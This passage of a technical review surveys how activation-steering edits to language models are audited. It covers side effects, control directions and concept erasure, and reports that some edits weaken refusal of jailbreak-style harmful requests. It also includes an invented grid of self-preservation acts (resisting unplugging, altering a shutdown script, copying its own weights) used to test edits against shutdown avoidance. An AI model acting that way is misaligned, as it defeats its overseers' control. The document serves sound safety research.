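They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with five methods, each time targeting refusal or one kind of bias or hallucination, and tested all the other areas. Their *entanglement* score summarises the changes outside the target:

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d' - y_d\right)^2}$$

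where $y_d$ and $y_d'$ are the scores on dataset $d$ before and after steering, and $n$ is the number of datasets outside the target. Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling out. It also means that an improvement counts as much as a loss of the same size, so entanglement measures how much changed and not how much got worse.

The same entanglement score can result from one serious failure or a general drift. If results on 16 datasets each change by 5 points, the entanglement is 5 points. It is also 5 points if one result changes by 20 points and the other 15 stay the same. A developer also needs the result for each dataset, especially if the 20-point change is in refusal.

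Social behaviour and normative judgement changed the most, by more than 10 points on Llama-3.1-8B and about 5 on the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2 points in every case. This doesn't show that steering leaves reasoning intact, because Siu and colleagues had filtered out the most disruptive settings in these runs and their main reasoning tests were multiple-choice. But an edit can pass a standard ability test and still alter how a model treats its users.

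Side effects also varied between models in direction and size. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. Removing refusal made Llama-3.1-8B much more biased and worse at moral questions, but had little effect on either in Qwen-2.5-7B. A developer can't assume that an edit with acceptable side effects in one model will have the same ones in another.

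Side effects may also depend on whether a model has been fine-tuned. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 study of social bias, reports that steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones. Overall scores hid this difference. The study's hypothesis is that fine-tuning squeezes activations into fewer directions and so entangles unrelated behaviours. If the finding holds more widely, it is a problem for editing drives, because the assistants that developers want to edit are fine-tuned.

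Siu and colleagues also tested whether limiting KL divergence on neutral prompts is a useful safeguard. In the standard setting, they discarded any combination of layer and strength that raised the average divergence on these prompts above 0.1. Without this rule, steering changed refusal and hallucination more effectively, but entanglement often more than doubled. The cut-off evidently screens out many harmful settings, but some of the benefit must come from choosing weaker edits, since it also made steering less effective.

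A third setting dropped the cut-off and applied the edit only to prompts that resembled the target. For refusal, this was as effective as the unrestricted edit, and entanglement stayed close to that of the standard setting. It did worse for bias, because the bias questions were so similar to ordinary instructions that the edit was often applied when it shouldn't have been. Other behaviours also sometimes got worse. For example, steering Llama-3.1-8B against hallucination this way made it more biased and less likely to refuse harmful requests.

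### Does related behaviour survive hostile inputs?

The behaviours most closely related to the target need a harder test, because they may remain intact on familiar prompts but fail on unusual ones. Goyal and Daumé ran two such experiments, using five steering methods and four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In the first, they tried to reduce overrefusal without weakening the refusal of harmful requests. They measured refusal on plain harmful requests and then on 2,500 versions worded to get round a model's safeguards.

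The second experiment aimed to make models follow a supplied text when it contradicts what they learned in training. For example, Arkansas won the 1994 US college basketball championship, but if the text says that Duke won, the steered model should answer "Duke". With no text, it should still answer "Arkansas" from memory. It should also answer "Arkansas" if the text is about Kentucky winning in 1996, which is on the same topic but doesn't answer the question.

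Goyal and Daumé gave the methods a good chance of preserving the related behaviour. For overrefusal, they included harmful requests paired with refusals in the data used to build the vectors. The table shows percentages before and after steering with the simplest method, which adds the difference between average activations.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
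| **Overrefusal** | | | | |
| Helps with harmless requests that sound dangerous | 84 → 92 | 84 → 94 | 68 → 100 | 63 → 81 |
| Stays safe on plain harmful requests | 97 → 93 | 88 → 86 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 96 |
| Stays safe on hostile versions | 55 → 27 | 60 → 44 | 92 → 77 | 60 → 44 |
| **Following a text** | | | | |
| Follows a text that contradicts memory | 35 → 52 | 55 → 80 | 52 → 62 | 55 → 69 |
| Correct with no text | 49 → 48 | 42 → 40 | 32 → 27 | 18 → 20 |
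| Correct with an irrelevant text | 46 → 25 | 25 → 4 | 22 → 4 | 14 → 1 |

In both experiments, the edit worked and the related behaviour looked mostly intact on ordinary inputs. On Llama 3.1 8B, safety on plain harmful requests fell by 4 points, which an experimenter might well accept. On hostile versions of those requests, it fell by 28 points, to about half its original level. The other four methods lowered safety on the hostile versions by 19 to 30 points on the same model. In the second experiment, three of the four models almost stopped giving the right answer when the text was irrelevant, because steering had made them rely on whatever text they received.

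Vectors built without refusals in the data had about the same effect on overrefusal, and did about the same damage, as vectors built with them. Goyal and Daumé suggest that a vector that makes the model more helpful on harmless requests would also make it more helpful on hostile versions of harmful requests, because the two kinds of request have similar activations. Their activations lay close together in a two-dimensional plot. This is weak evidence, since the activations have thousands of dimensions, but it would explain why examples of plain harmful requests offered so little protection.

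Steering for a harmless purpose can also make models give harmful answers to plain harmful requests. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three models with vectors built only from harmless data. One vector made models more compliant, and the other made them answer in JSON, a standard data format. On Llama 3 8B, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%, but the share of 400 plain harmful requests that received a harmful answer rose from 2% to 38.5%. On Llama 2 7B, the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%, and harmful answers rose from 0% to 11.5%. Hostile inputs raised the share of harmful answers further.

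These losses are much larger than those Goyal and Daumé found on plain requests. One likely reason is that Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength to maximise the gap between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones, so a strength that weakened refusal across the board would have scored badly. Xiong and colleagues looked for side effects of vectors built for usefulness alone. This is closer to what happens when a developer doesn't think an edit is relevant to safety, and few people would expect a data format to affect refusal.

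In a token-by-token comparison of the original and steered models, the KL divergence was largest in the first few tokens of the reply, where a model normally starts either to refuse or to help, and then fell and levelled off. An audit of refusal should therefore report the divergence for the opening tokens separately, on harmful prompts as well as neutral ones.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) applied contrastive activation addition to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Steering towards sycophancy generally made the models less safe, while steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them safer. The rate of unsafe answers typically changed by less than 15 points on plain harmful requests, but on hostile ones it rose by as much as 57 points or fell by as much as 50, depending on the behaviour and the model. Within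 the Qwen family, the larger models changed more than the smaller ones, so results from small models may not predict how large ones will respond.

Li and colleagues found that the cosine between a steering vector and the model's refusal direction predicted these changes very well in five of the six models, with correlations of about −0.92 to −0.95. Vectors that pointed against refusal made the model less safe. There was no relationship in the smallest model. Ong and colleagues found no such relationship in any of their three models. The correlation between the cosine and the measured change in refusal was slightly negative, but it would have to be clearly positive for the cosine to be a useful warning.

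The two studies measured different things, and both results could be correct. Li and colleagues tested a small set of behaviours on clearly harmful requests, and their strongest correlations come from just one of three test conditions, the one with the clearest effect. Ong and colleagues tested about 50 steering directions and averaged the change in refusal over all six sets of prompts, only one of which contained borderline requests. The cosine may predict when a model will stop refusing under pressure without predicting small changes in how readily it refuses.

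Li and colleagues also have some causal evidence, because removing the part of a vector that lay along the refusal direction consistently reduced the vector's effect on safety. But *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that reliably isolating the part of a vector that harms safety takes more than any single known direction. The behavioural test is therefore still needed when a vector has a low cosine with the refusal direction. It also has to be repeated whenever the vector, layer or strength changes, as Xiong and colleagues recommend.

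### What a fixed list cannot catch

The audits described so far can find only changes that their designers thought to look for. Even an audit of sixty-seven behaviours would not reveal that an edited model had started to flatter one political party or give worse advice to people who mention their age. The problem is worse for edits to drives, because nobody knows which other tendencies depend on the same mechanisms. Looking for unexpected changes requires a method that does not start with a list of behaviours to test.

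*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses other language models to propose how an edited model's behaviour differs from the original's. The researchers give both models the same prompts and group the prompts by topic. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ, such as "the edited model gives more warnings".

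A model that reads 20 pairs of answers will nearly always report some difference, so the next step is a blind test. A second language model receives the hypothesis and one answer to a new prompt, with no label showing which model wrote it, and scores how well the answer fits the description of each model. If the hypothesis is right, the scores for the two models should differ. Pope and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure across the hypotheses for each set of prompts, because testing dozens of hypotheses carries the same risk of false alarms as testing dozens of behaviours.

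They first tested the method on changes they had planted. They instructed a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. In all four runs for every persona, at least one hypothesis from an unrelated group of prompts described the persona correctly. On average, 65% of the unrelated groups produced such a hypothesis. This is a good result, but a persona instruction changes a model's answers a great deal, and the side effects of an edit may be much subtler.

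Real changes to models produced subtler differences than the planted personas did. Pope and colleagues measured how well each hypothesis told two models apart using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen answer from one model scores higher than one from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the hypothesis is useless, and 1 means it separates the models perfectly. The planted personas gave an average of 0.94. When the researchers compared a knowledge-edited model with its original, on prompts about personality and opinions, about 41 of 135 hypotheses survived the blind test, with an average AUC of only 0.63. Those differences are probably real, but they are too small to identify the edited model reliably from a single answer.

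The method doesn't use a list of behaviours, but it can only detect changes that its prompts bring out. For example, if an edit to reduce shutdown avoidance changed the model's behaviour only when it was managing other AI systems, questions about opinions and trivia would not reveal the change.

Researchers can also search for side effects by looking inside the model. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) runs a model on large collections of general text before and after fine-tuning or unlearning (training that removes knowledge), compares the activations, and uses the features that differ to predict side effects. It reports high accuracy in three settings, including emergent misalignment. The method may miss changes in narrow subjects that general text rarely covers, and a difference in activations doesn't prove that the edit caused a particular change in behaviour.

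Open-ended auditing is more useful for finding possible side effects than for showing that there are none. A developer could first run it on a wide range of prompts, including some in which the model acts as an agent, and read the hypotheses that survive testing. The developer could then add any that matter to the fixed list of behaviours and measure the size of each change using new prompts and several steering strengths.

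## Was it the intended drive that changed?

Suppose an edit against sycophancy passes every test so far. The model keeps its abilities, writes clearly and treats other requests much as before, and it now more often contradicts users who are wrong. The conclusion that the edit weakened the model's drive to please combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The first claim is that the behaviour changed. Comparing the edited model with the original on new questions can establish this if the comparison covers the models' answers as well as their probabilities. In a test on 1,024 new statements, Luo and colleagues found that steering moved Qwen3-14B's scores towards the correct answers without detectably changing how many it got right. Two other models failed the test on scores as well as on the number of correct answers.

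The second claim is that this direction caused the change, and that an equally strong push in another direction would not have. To test this, the experimenter must also apply *control directions*, which lack the intended meaning, at a matched dose.

The third claim is that the direction represents the drive to please. An edit could make a model contradict mistaken users just by making it say "no" more often to everyone. Testing the claim therefore requires situations in which a model with a weaker drive to please would behave differently from one that says "no" more often to everyone.

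### Choosing control directions

The simplest control is a random vector of the same length as the real one. If the real vector changes the behaviour and random vectors don't, the change is not just an effect of disturbing the model. But this is a weak test, since most random directions barely affect a model's output.

A label-shuffled control is a stricter test. The experimenter uses the same pairs of answers that produced the real vector, but randomly chooses which answer in each pair to label as showing the behaviour. The text and procedure stay the same, so the resulting vector lacks only the consistent link to the behaviour. If shuffled vectors work as well as the real one, the labels contributed little.

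The strictest of the usual controls also matches the real vector's KL divergence on unrelated prompts, which removes the objection that the controls were too weak. Matching sets the strength of a vector's effect but not its direction, so it works with both random and shuffled vectors. On average, Raj's vectors outperformed all three kinds of control by a wide margin.

For shuffled vectors, though, an average effect near zero is weak evidence. Reversing every coin toss produces the opposite vector, so large effects in both directions cancel out. Counting how many individual controls match the real vector's effect is more informative.

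Even then, the answer depends on which directions the experimenter includes. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task with other directions of equal length. In a Llama model, the intended vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, and none of the four comparison directions exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended vector scored 0.54, higher than a random vector (0.18) but lower than three structured comparison directions (0.61 to 0.67). An experimenter who had tested only the random vector would have wrongly concluded that the effect was specific to the intended one.

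### An audit with 960 controls

Luo and colleagues' main audit, SteerCheck, tested an anti-sycophancy vector at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B on 128 questions. Each question offers two answers, and the audit measured how much the vector changed the difference between the model's scores for them. The real vector raised this difference by 4.23 on average, which multiplies the odds of the intended answer by nearly 70.

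They compared it with 960 control directions, all matched to it on KL divergence. A third were random. A third were random mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations vary most, so the disturbance resembled the model's normal variation. The rest were sign-randomised, using the coin-toss version of label shuffling described above.

Their first attempt used only 100 controls per family, and it could not have succeeded. If $k$ of the $B$ controls do at least as well as the real vector, the p-value is

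$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

With 100 controls per family, the smallest possible p-value is $1/101$, or 0.0099, just below the threshold of 0.01 that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. But they were testing against three families, and the Holm correction for multiple tests multiplies the smallest p-value by three, to about 0.03. Even a vector that beat every control would have missed the threshold. With 320 controls per family, the smallest corrected value is $3/321$, or 0.0093. Raj drew 20 controls of each kind, so the smallest possible p-value for any single comparison in that study was about 0.048, even without correction.

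The table shows the results for the average effect. The last two columns describe how closely the controls pointed along the real vector.

| Control family | 95th percentile of effect | Controls that beat the real vector | Corrected p-value | Standard deviation of cosine | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Main activation directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.34 | 7.8% |
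| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.58 | 25.3% |

The real vector beat the first two families but narrowly failed to beat the third. Luo and colleagues had decided beforehand that it must beat all three, so the result was negative.

The final column suggests why the third family was hard to beat. A quarter of the sign-randomised controls had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that beat it were close copies of it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

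This happens because the coin tosses rarely cancel exactly. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two activations in pair $i$, and $u$ the direction of the real vector. Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly

$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}(d_i \cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}(\lVert d_i \rVert)}$$

where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. Suppose every difference has length 1, with 0.6 of it along $u$ and the rest in a direction of its own. After coin tosses on 100 pairs, the average typically has a length of about 0.1, with a component along $u$ of around 0.06. With 10,000 pairs, the two figures are 0.01 and 0.006. The ratio is 0.6 in both cases, so collecting more pairs doesn't help. The measured value of $A$ was 0.61, close to the observed spread of 0.58.

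A failure against sign-randomised controls is therefore ambiguous. The p-value is still valid if the orientation of each pair would be arbitrary without a real effect. But the test compares the real vector with a group that includes near-copies of it, so a vector that truly represents the behaviour could fail. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting $A$ and the cosines alongside the p-value, which takes almost no computing.

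### How much a random direction achieves

The same data also make the success against random controls less impressive. The random vectors raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the real vector's effect. Disturbing Qwen3-14B in a random direction was evidently enough to move it towards the intended answer.

Directions only loosely related to the real vector did much better than that. Controls with a cosine of around 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of its effect, and those around 0.5 had 85%. Controls pointing roughly the opposite way, with a cosine of −0.88, had an effect of −80%. The direction clearly matters, since reversing it reverses the result. But many directions with a positive cosine work nearly as well, so beating random vectors doesn't show that this one is the model's representation of sycophancy. Luo and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the results, for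 one behaviour at one layer of one model, so the exact percentages may not carry over.

The audit also included a *tail test*, which looks at the questions where steering did worst. Luo and colleagues ranked the 128 changes in score and took the seventh lowest, close to the fifth percentile. For the real vector it was −1.5, so on at least seven questions the edit pushed the model noticeably towards the answer it was supposed to avoid. The vector failed this test against all three families. The reported p-values imply that about 310 of the 320 random directions did better. One likely reason is that the real vector has larger effects in general, including unwanted ones. Luo and colleagues caution that they don't know how sensitive the tail test is, so they treat the failure as a lack of proof that the vector is specific.

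Some vectors can pass the full set of tests. In a separate study with 999 controls per family, a vector that makes a model continue English text in French passed every test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector against toxic language passed them all in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of these passes held up when Luo and colleagues allowed for a modest violation of the assumption behind the coin tosses.

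Random directions can also push a behaviour away from the target. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo-3.1-32B as it wrote stories, using a direction that predicts whether the next event will change a relationship between characters. Without steering, about 40% of events changed a relationship. Subtracting the direction lowered that share by 24 percentage points at one strength and 33 at twice that strength. A single random direction at right angles to it lowered the share by 7 and 8 points at the same strengths. So perhaps a quarter of the suppressing edit's apparent success came simply from disturbing the model.

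Comparing the edit with the random direction instead of the unedited model corrects for this. The effect of suppressing the direction shrinks to 18 and 25 points, and the effect of adding it grows from 17 and 26 points to 24 and 34. Both effects remain large, so the direction does more than a random one. But with only one random direction, it is unclear whether a drop of 7 points is typical. The correction matters most for edits meant to weaken a drive, because a random disturbance may weaken it too.

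In the same experiment on Gemma-4-31B, adding and subtracting the direction at the two highest strengths both reduced the share of relationship events to zero, because every story had degenerated into broken text. If only subtraction had been tested, this would have looked like complete suppression of the intended drive.

Sometimes an edit has no more effect than a random vector. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to fetch a key and unlock a door. The activations at the end of the model's reasoning predicted fairly well how settled it was on its next move (rank correlation 0.77). But when the researchers added a direction associated with a different move, the model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random vector of equal length.

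Replacing the activations for the whole stretch of up to 12 tokens with those from another decision worked better, redirecting the model in 21% of cases. Adding one sentence to the model's reasoning, which stated that its second choice was the correct move, worked far better. It switched the model's choice in every case where the model was less than 70% sure, and in 62.5% of cases where it was at least 95% sure. These results show that the model could be redirected, even though the vector failed to do so.

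The edit failed partly because it tried to change which move the model settled on, while the readable quantity was how settled the model was. Okcu and colleagues also had no direction known to work in this model, so they could not check whether their method could succeed. Still, the result is a warning that a classifier's ability to read a drive from a model's activations doesn't imply that editing those activations will change the drive.

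### Less sycophantic, or just more contrary?

Even a direction that outperforms every control may not represent the intended drive. For example, Luo and colleagues derived their anti-sycophancy vector from pairs in which the answer to be promoted always began with "No" and the other with "Yes", so the vector may partly represent disagreement itself.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) looked for a similar problem by changing how the answers were encoded. Steering vectors beat random vectors of equal length by a wide margin under the original encoding, with a standardised effect of 4.9, but had zero effect when the encoding was reversed. A vector that carried only the behaviour would have worked equally well under both encodings, and one that carried only the answer label would have pushed the model the wrong way under the reversed one. A zero effect would be expected if the vectors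 carried both and the two roughly cancelled.

Luo and colleagues checked for contrariness with 64 facts, each written in two versions. In one, the user asserts something false, and in the other, the user asserts the truth. A model that has become less sycophantic should correct the false claim and still agree with the true one, while a model that has become contrary will contradict both.

They ran this test on Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored each model's answers in two ways. Steering improved the score with mistaken users in all four cases, which is the result most papers would report. In three of the four, it also lowered the score with users who were right. The exception was Qwen under one scoring method, but even there the number of mistaken users it answered correctly went from 51 of 64 to 50, so the higher score did not reflect more correct answers.

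Three people then rated the models' free-text answers, and the pattern reversed. The edited DeepSeek model stated the correct fact to 11 more of the 64 mistaken users than before, with no sign of harm to the others. The edited Qwen model did so for only one more. An experimenter using only choice scores would have concluded that the edit reduced sycophancy in Qwen and made DeepSeek contrary. One using only free text would have concluded that it worked only in DeepSeek. Free text is more relevant to a claim about a drive, although these answers were short and the test had only 64 facts.

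### Systems whose goals are visible

An edit is easier to judge when the system visibly moves towards its goal. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a small network that had learned to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner, so it had learned two goals that could not be told apart in training.

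The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network seemed to track the position of the cheese. They tested this by replacing the activations in those channels with activations from a different maze. The network changed its preferred move at a key junction in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

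This is a better control than a random vector because both edits insert activations the network itself produced in a maze with different walls. The edits differ only in whether the cheese's position changed. The 11% measures how often the edit affected the choice through anything other than the goal.

Setting one of 32,768 activations to a high value was often enough to send the network to the corresponding part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the goal. Editing one representation of a drive could likewise leave other representations of that drive active.

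The maze network is tiny and now mainly of historical interest, but two studies from 2026 apply the same logic to robot controllers built on language models. These controllers turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Both studies used simulated robots, and software checked which task the robot had completed.

Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, tested the 7-billion-parameter model OpenVLA. In one experiment, they changed the written instruction while the robot was working and made no internal edit. The robot followed the new instruction in 99 of 285 runs. It stalled and completed nothing in 163, and in the other 23 it completed a wrong goal, which in at least six cases was the original task.

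These figures show the difference between disabling a goal and replacing it. The change of instruction worked in at least 262 of the 285 runs (92%) if success means no longer completing the original task, but in 35% if it means pursuing the new goal. Most tests of edits against shutdown avoidance use the first kind of criterion. They count how often the model stops resisting, so a model that stalls would pass.

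Srivastava and Aqlan then edited the activations, and the result depended on the layer. A fixed vector added to the instruction tokens at layer 8 made the robot complete the other task in 12 of 18 runs. Between layers 12 and 20, fixed vectors and one-off replacements of the prompt's activations redirected none of 158 runs.

One of those failed edits changed only the start of the movement. OpenVLA writes each movement as a series of tokens that stand for numbers. Replacing the activation at the end of the prompt at layer 16 changed the first number by 95% of the intended amount, but the remaining numbers by 4% at most. The model could still use the unedited instruction when it produced the later tokens. When the researchers instead replaced the activations at every movement token, they redirected 7 of 18 runs at layer 16 and 15 of 18 at layer 24. A test based only on the first token would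 have counted the failed edit as a success. A multiple-choice question about shutdown has the same weakness, because it also tests only the first token.

In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) left the instruction unchanged and edited the activations for one word in it, such as "stove". They used a sparse autoencoder on the controller π0.5 to set the features for that word to zero and write in the features for another word, such as "cabinet". In the best scenes, the robot completed the other task in 20 of 20 runs, about as often as the unedited robot did when given the instruction for that task. In one of these scenes, writing in random features instead redirected none of the runs.

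They also tried zeroing the old word's features without writing in the new ones. In the five scenes where the full swap worked in at least 16 of 20 runs, zeroing alone redirected the robot in at most 1 of 20. So zeroing was not enough to install the new goal, and it may not have fully erased the old one, because removing single features related to the goal word hardly ever stopped the robot from doing its original task.

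Some of their random controls had surprisingly high success rates, up to 17 of 20. Most of these came from one type of autoencoder, where the random edits were typically between 16 and 54 times as large as the real difference between the two words. The high rates may also be partly due to scenes that offered few alternatives. In two scenes, the robot had to choose between two bowls, so a robot that had merely lost track of its goal could easily pick up the "right" one by chance. Questions with two possible answers have the same problem.

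With no instruction, π0.5 still completed 61 of 100 runs in one set of tasks, presumably by repeating trained behavior. Perales Valdes and Garg therefore used only scenes where the robot usually failed without an instruction, since an edit to the goal can change the robot's behavior only where that behavior depends on the goal. This precaution is just as useful for language models.

The robot results come from one controller each, and most of the OpenVLA edits had only 18 runs, so zero successes is compatible with a success rate of up to 18%. The robots' goals also differed from drives because they came from an instruction, and the researchers knew which words to edit. The maze network's goals came from training, which makes them more like drives, but their object was still a visible piece of cheese. A drive to avoid shutdown has no single word or location, so the experimenter has to infer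 it from a pattern of behaviour.

### A test grid for survival instinct

One way to look for such a pattern is to test the model both in situations where the drive should appear in different forms and in situations where the same act has another cause. The following table gives invented counts of how many runs, out of 100, the model performs the act described. In the first three rows, the most likely cause is a drive to keep running. In the fourth, the cause is a drive to finish the task, and in the fifth, it is an order.

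| Situation and act | Unedited | Drive weakened | Only its talk changed | Less willing to interfere | Less able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked whether it consents to being unplugged, it refuses | 60 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Its task is finished and a script is about to switch it off; it alters the script | 40 | 8 | 38 | 8 | 8 |
| A new model is about to replace it; it copies its own weights elsewhere | 20 | 4 | 19 | 4 | 3 |
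| Its task is unfinished and another machine it needs is about to shut down; it blocks the shutdown | 50 | 48 | 49 | 10 | 9 |
| The operator tells it to disable a shutdown script; it does so | 95 | 94 | 95 | 93 | 25 |

Refusals fall sharply under all four explanations, so the first row cannot distinguish between them. A dataset of questions about being unplugged provides roughly this evidence. The second and third rows identify an edit that changed only what the model says about itself, because the model's actions stay the same.

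The fourth row is the most informative because the model's own survival is not at stake there. An edit that weakened only the drive should leave that result almost unchanged. If the model also stops protecting the other machine, the edit has probably made it less persistent or more reluctant to interfere with anything. The fifth row shows whether the model can still alter a script when told to. If it can't, the lower results in the rows above may be due to lost ability.

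When the drive is weakened, the rate of altering the script falls by 32 points in the second row and the rate of blocking the shutdown falls by 2 points in the fourth, so 30 points of the change are specific to the model's own survival. For the model that is less willing to interfere, the rates fall by 32 and 40 points, which leaves no change that a survival drive would need to explain.

A real test would not give such tidy results. In some situations the act will have mixed causes. For example, a model might copy its weights in order to continue its work. It helps to write several versions of each row, with different wording and tools, and to drop any version in which the unedited model almost never performs the act. The experimenter should also repeat the grid with control directions matched on KL divergence, and again with the real direction reversed. Reversing the direction ought to raise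 the figures in the first three rows and leave the last two unchanged.

Recording what the edited model does instead of resisting is also useful. The model might hand over its notes and let the script run, which is a different response to the shutdown. But if it stops acting as soon as the word "shutdown" appears, it has stalled, like the robots in 163 of the OpenVLA runs, and would be of little use in any job where shutdowns are routine.

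The grid needs many runs because the crucial rows are those where nothing should change. With 100 runs per model, a fall from 50 to 48 has a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 16 points to a rise of about 12, which is too wide to rule out a substantial loss of persistence. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take about 770 runs of each model for that row alone.

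## Which kinds of edit do the least damage?

A developer who has evidence that a direction represents the intended drive can still edit along it in many ways, which can differ a lot in collateral damage. Published results don't support a single ranking of these methods, because studies use different models, targets and strengths, and a weak edit tends to look safer than a strong one whatever the method. A fair comparison must use the same model and target for each method, and either hold them to the same limit on damage or match their effects. A few studies meet this standard. For the rest, it is more useful to ask what each kind of edit holds fixed by design and what it leaves free to change.

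### Erasing a direction

Ablation replaces part of an activation with a neutral value. *Zero ablation* sets the output of a model component to zero. *Mean ablation* sets it to its average on ordinary text, so that later layers receive an input similar to their usual one.

The same choice exists for a single direction. Directional ablation in its usual form sets the component along the direction $u$ to zero. The mean version is

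$$h' = h - \left((h - \mu)\cdot u\right)u$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. Suppose activations on ordinary text extend between 18 and 22 units along $u$, with an average of 20. Zeroing the component moves every activation by about 20 units, while setting it to the average moves none of them by more than 2. Both versions hold fixed everything at right angles to $u$ in the edited layer. Neither restricts what later layers do with the result.

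*LEACE* (2023) works out the smallest edit to a model's activations that stops every linear classifier from detecting a concept, a method called least-squares concept erasure. It proves that linear classifiers can do no better than guessing if and only if the activations have the same average with and without the concept. The paper now matters mainly for its mathematics, since its experiments used BERT and other early models.

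With two classes, such as texts that show a behaviour and texts that don't, the solution simplifies to

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the two class averages, which is how researchers usually build a steering vector, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in an activation vary together. Directional ablation and LEACE both subtract a multiple of $\delta$, but the multiple in LEACE accounts for correlations.

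Suppose an activation has two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The classes differ on average only in the first number. Mean ablation sets the first number to 0, for an average squared change of 1. LEACE sets it to 0.8 times the second number, which is the best linear prediction of the first number from the second, for an average squared change of only 0.36. A linear classifier can't use this prediction to tell the classes apart, because the second number has the same average in both.

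### What "least change" guarantees

LEACE makes the smallest average squared change of any linear edit (allowing a constant shift) that erases the concept. This is true however the directions are weighted, including when the weights are the Fisher information. LEACE would therefore cause the least KL divergence of any such edit if the change were small and the Fisher information were the same for every text. In practice, the Fisher information varies from text to text, and erasing a concept can be a large change.

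Even the smallest possible edit can do a lot of damage if the model's predictions depend on the information it removes. One experiment in *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B. This raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing a random subspace of the same size left the loss at 0.69, so the damage came from losing the part-of-speech information.

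An earlier method, SAL, which ignores correlations, raised the loss to 3.24 bits when it erased the same concept from the same model. LEACE did less damage than SAL on all seven models tested. But on three of the four Pythia models, even LEACE left predictions worse than guesses based on word frequencies alone. A drive is presumably less essential than grammar, but removing it would still damage anything else that depends on the same information.

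Later layers may also recover information that linear classifiers cannot. If one class has values of −1 and 1 equally often and the other always has 0, the averages match, but a layer that computes the absolute value can tell the classes apart perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can sometimes rank the classes better than chance when their averages are equal. If one class has a value of −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 the rest of the time, while the other always has 0, both averages are 0, but a member of the second class scores higher in two-thirds of the pairs.

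Further training can bring back some of an erased bias. In another experiment, *LEACE* removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then used a classifier to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and a measure of the gap in accuracy between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the edited representations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but it also raised the gap to 0.158. A developer who ablates a drive and then fine-tunes the model should therefore test for the drive again.

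An eraser can also preserve chosen information. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a method called SPLINCE meets the same condition as LEACE while preserving the covariance between the activations and a task label. In principle, a developer could use it to erase a direction for shutdown avoidance while keeping the linear information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

An erasure method can't make up for a badly chosen direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds a direction for broad misbehaviour from misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts. This direction may also encode differences in content or style, so the paper doesn't treat it as a direct measure of misalignment. Ablating such a direction could change how a model writes as well as improve its behaviour.

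### Acting only where the behaviour appears

A fixed steering vector changes every token, including those where there is nothing to correct. Conditional methods try to leave those tokens alone. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, introduce a gate called DSAS, which they can attach to any steering method. If $T(h)$ is the activation after ordinary steering, the gated version is

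$$h' = \left(1 - g(h)\right)h + g(h)\,T(h)$$

where $g(h)$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the token is untouched, and at 1 it gets the full edit. The gate is a small classifier in each edited layer, trained to tell activations on unwanted text from activations on neutral text. For toxic language, 32 sentences of each kind were enough to train it.

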